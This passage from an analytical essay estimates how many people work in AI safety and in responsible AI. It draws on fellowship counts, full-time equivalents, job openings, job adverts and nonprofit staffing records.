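Kairos, which supports student groups and trains field-builders, gives the same range in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* and says that more than 20 research fellowships have launched in recent years. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the figure at around 2,000 research fellows and 300 others, and credits Kairos and another organisation, Constellation. These are probably versions of one estimate rather than independent ones.

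The comparison makes more sense in full-time equivalents (FTEs), because a fellowship is only a few months' work. Suppose there are 2,250 fellows, of whom half work full-time for 12 weeks (480 hours) and half work 160 hours in part-time programmes like SPAR. Together they work 720,000 hours. At 1,800 hours per full-time year, that is 400 FTEs.

Some people also take more than one place. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) includes a researcher who had already completed fellowships at both LASR Labs and MATS. About one in five alumni in Clay's dataset had done more than one fellowship. However, an annual total counts someone twice only if they did both fellowships in the same year. If one in ten participants did two fellowships in 2026, the 2,250 places would go to about 2,050 people.

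That is still far more people than the field can employ. If organisations outside government had 970 staff and grew by 25% in a year, they would create about 240 posts. If 10% of their staff left, they would also need about 100 replacements. That would make about 340 openings, or one for every six fellows, and some would go to people who had never done a fellowship.

A shortage of supervisors explains part of this. MATS also heard from some larger organisations that had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't because internal rules limited their headcount. Another fellowship or senior researcher wouldn't help those organisations unless management approved more posts.

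The fellows may also have the wrong skills for some vacancies. 80,000 Hours describes a round of the IAPS fellowship that drew thousands of applications, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos says that field-builders have since shifted much of their effort towards training generalists, which could fill more posts without adding researchers.

The claim that about 80% of alumni work in the field is hard to apply to all 2,050 fellows, because it would mean more than 1,600 people joining AI safety in a single year. The 80% comes mostly from selective, full-time programmes, whereas many SPAR participants keep their existing job or go back to a degree.

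The headcount is probably too low as well. MATS's figures imply that about 550 of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who have taken BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety roles. Some of these people work in government, and some attended both programmes. Even so, if McAleese's headcount were right, BlueDot would have taught almost everyone in the field, which is unlikely. Either BlueDot defines an AI safety role broadly, or McAleese missed many people.

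Independent researchers are especially easy to miss, because no employer lists them on a team page. They made up 29% of the alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey. Counting them, along with more of the staff at AI companies and universities, could plausibly bring the estimate of the workforce outside government to between 1,500 and 2,500. That range is a rough judgement, but it would fit the alumni figures better than 970 does.

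### No headcount for responsible AI

McAleese's count can't measure the responsible AI workforce. His tables include the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, with 15 FTEs each, but omit Data & Society, Mozilla and DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded. Adding those three next year would raise his total even if none of them had hired anyone. The tables also leave out banks, insurers and accounting firms, which employ many responsible AI practitioners.

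Job adverts allow a very rough guess at the size of the American responsible AI workforce. Bittle's figures imply about 1,100 American adverts for responsible AI jobs in 2023. If employers filled every post and people stayed for three years on average, about 3,300 people would hold such jobs at any one time, which would be more than the worldwide AI safety workforce outside government.

The real figure could be much lower, because some adverts are for ghost jobs or mention responsible AI only in passing. It could also be much higher, because thousands of lawyers and risk managers may have taken on AI as an extra duty.

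The evidence on growth is mixed. Job adverts that mention responsible AI have become more common, but several technology companies have cut their specialist teams, and privacy teams have shrunk. The work may be spreading through legal and risk departments while the number of specialists grows slowly or, in some companies, falls.

The trend is no clearer among nonprofits and universities. Membership of the Public Interest Technology University Network more than doubled in a few years, but a university can join without employing anyone new. Mozilla offered fewer than half as many fellowships for 2026 as for 2018–19, which reduces one route into the field but doesn't show how many people the field employs.

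Attendance at ACM FAccT would be easy to track, starting from the 450 or more people its organisers expected in 2018. But attendance also depends on the conference's location, ticket prices and who can get a visa, so a fall in one year might mean very little. Counting people who publish at FAccT in at least two of the previous three years would be more reliable, though it would still miss most practitioners in companies, who have little reason to write papers.

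Staff numbers would be better still. American nonprofits' public tax returns list how many people they employed during the year, so a researcher could use them to trace Data & Society's growth. The figure includes part-time staff and anyone who left during the year, so it shouldn't be compared with McAleese's FTEs, but it would work well for comparing the same organisation over time. A researcher could collect ten years of figures for 20 nonprofits in about a week.
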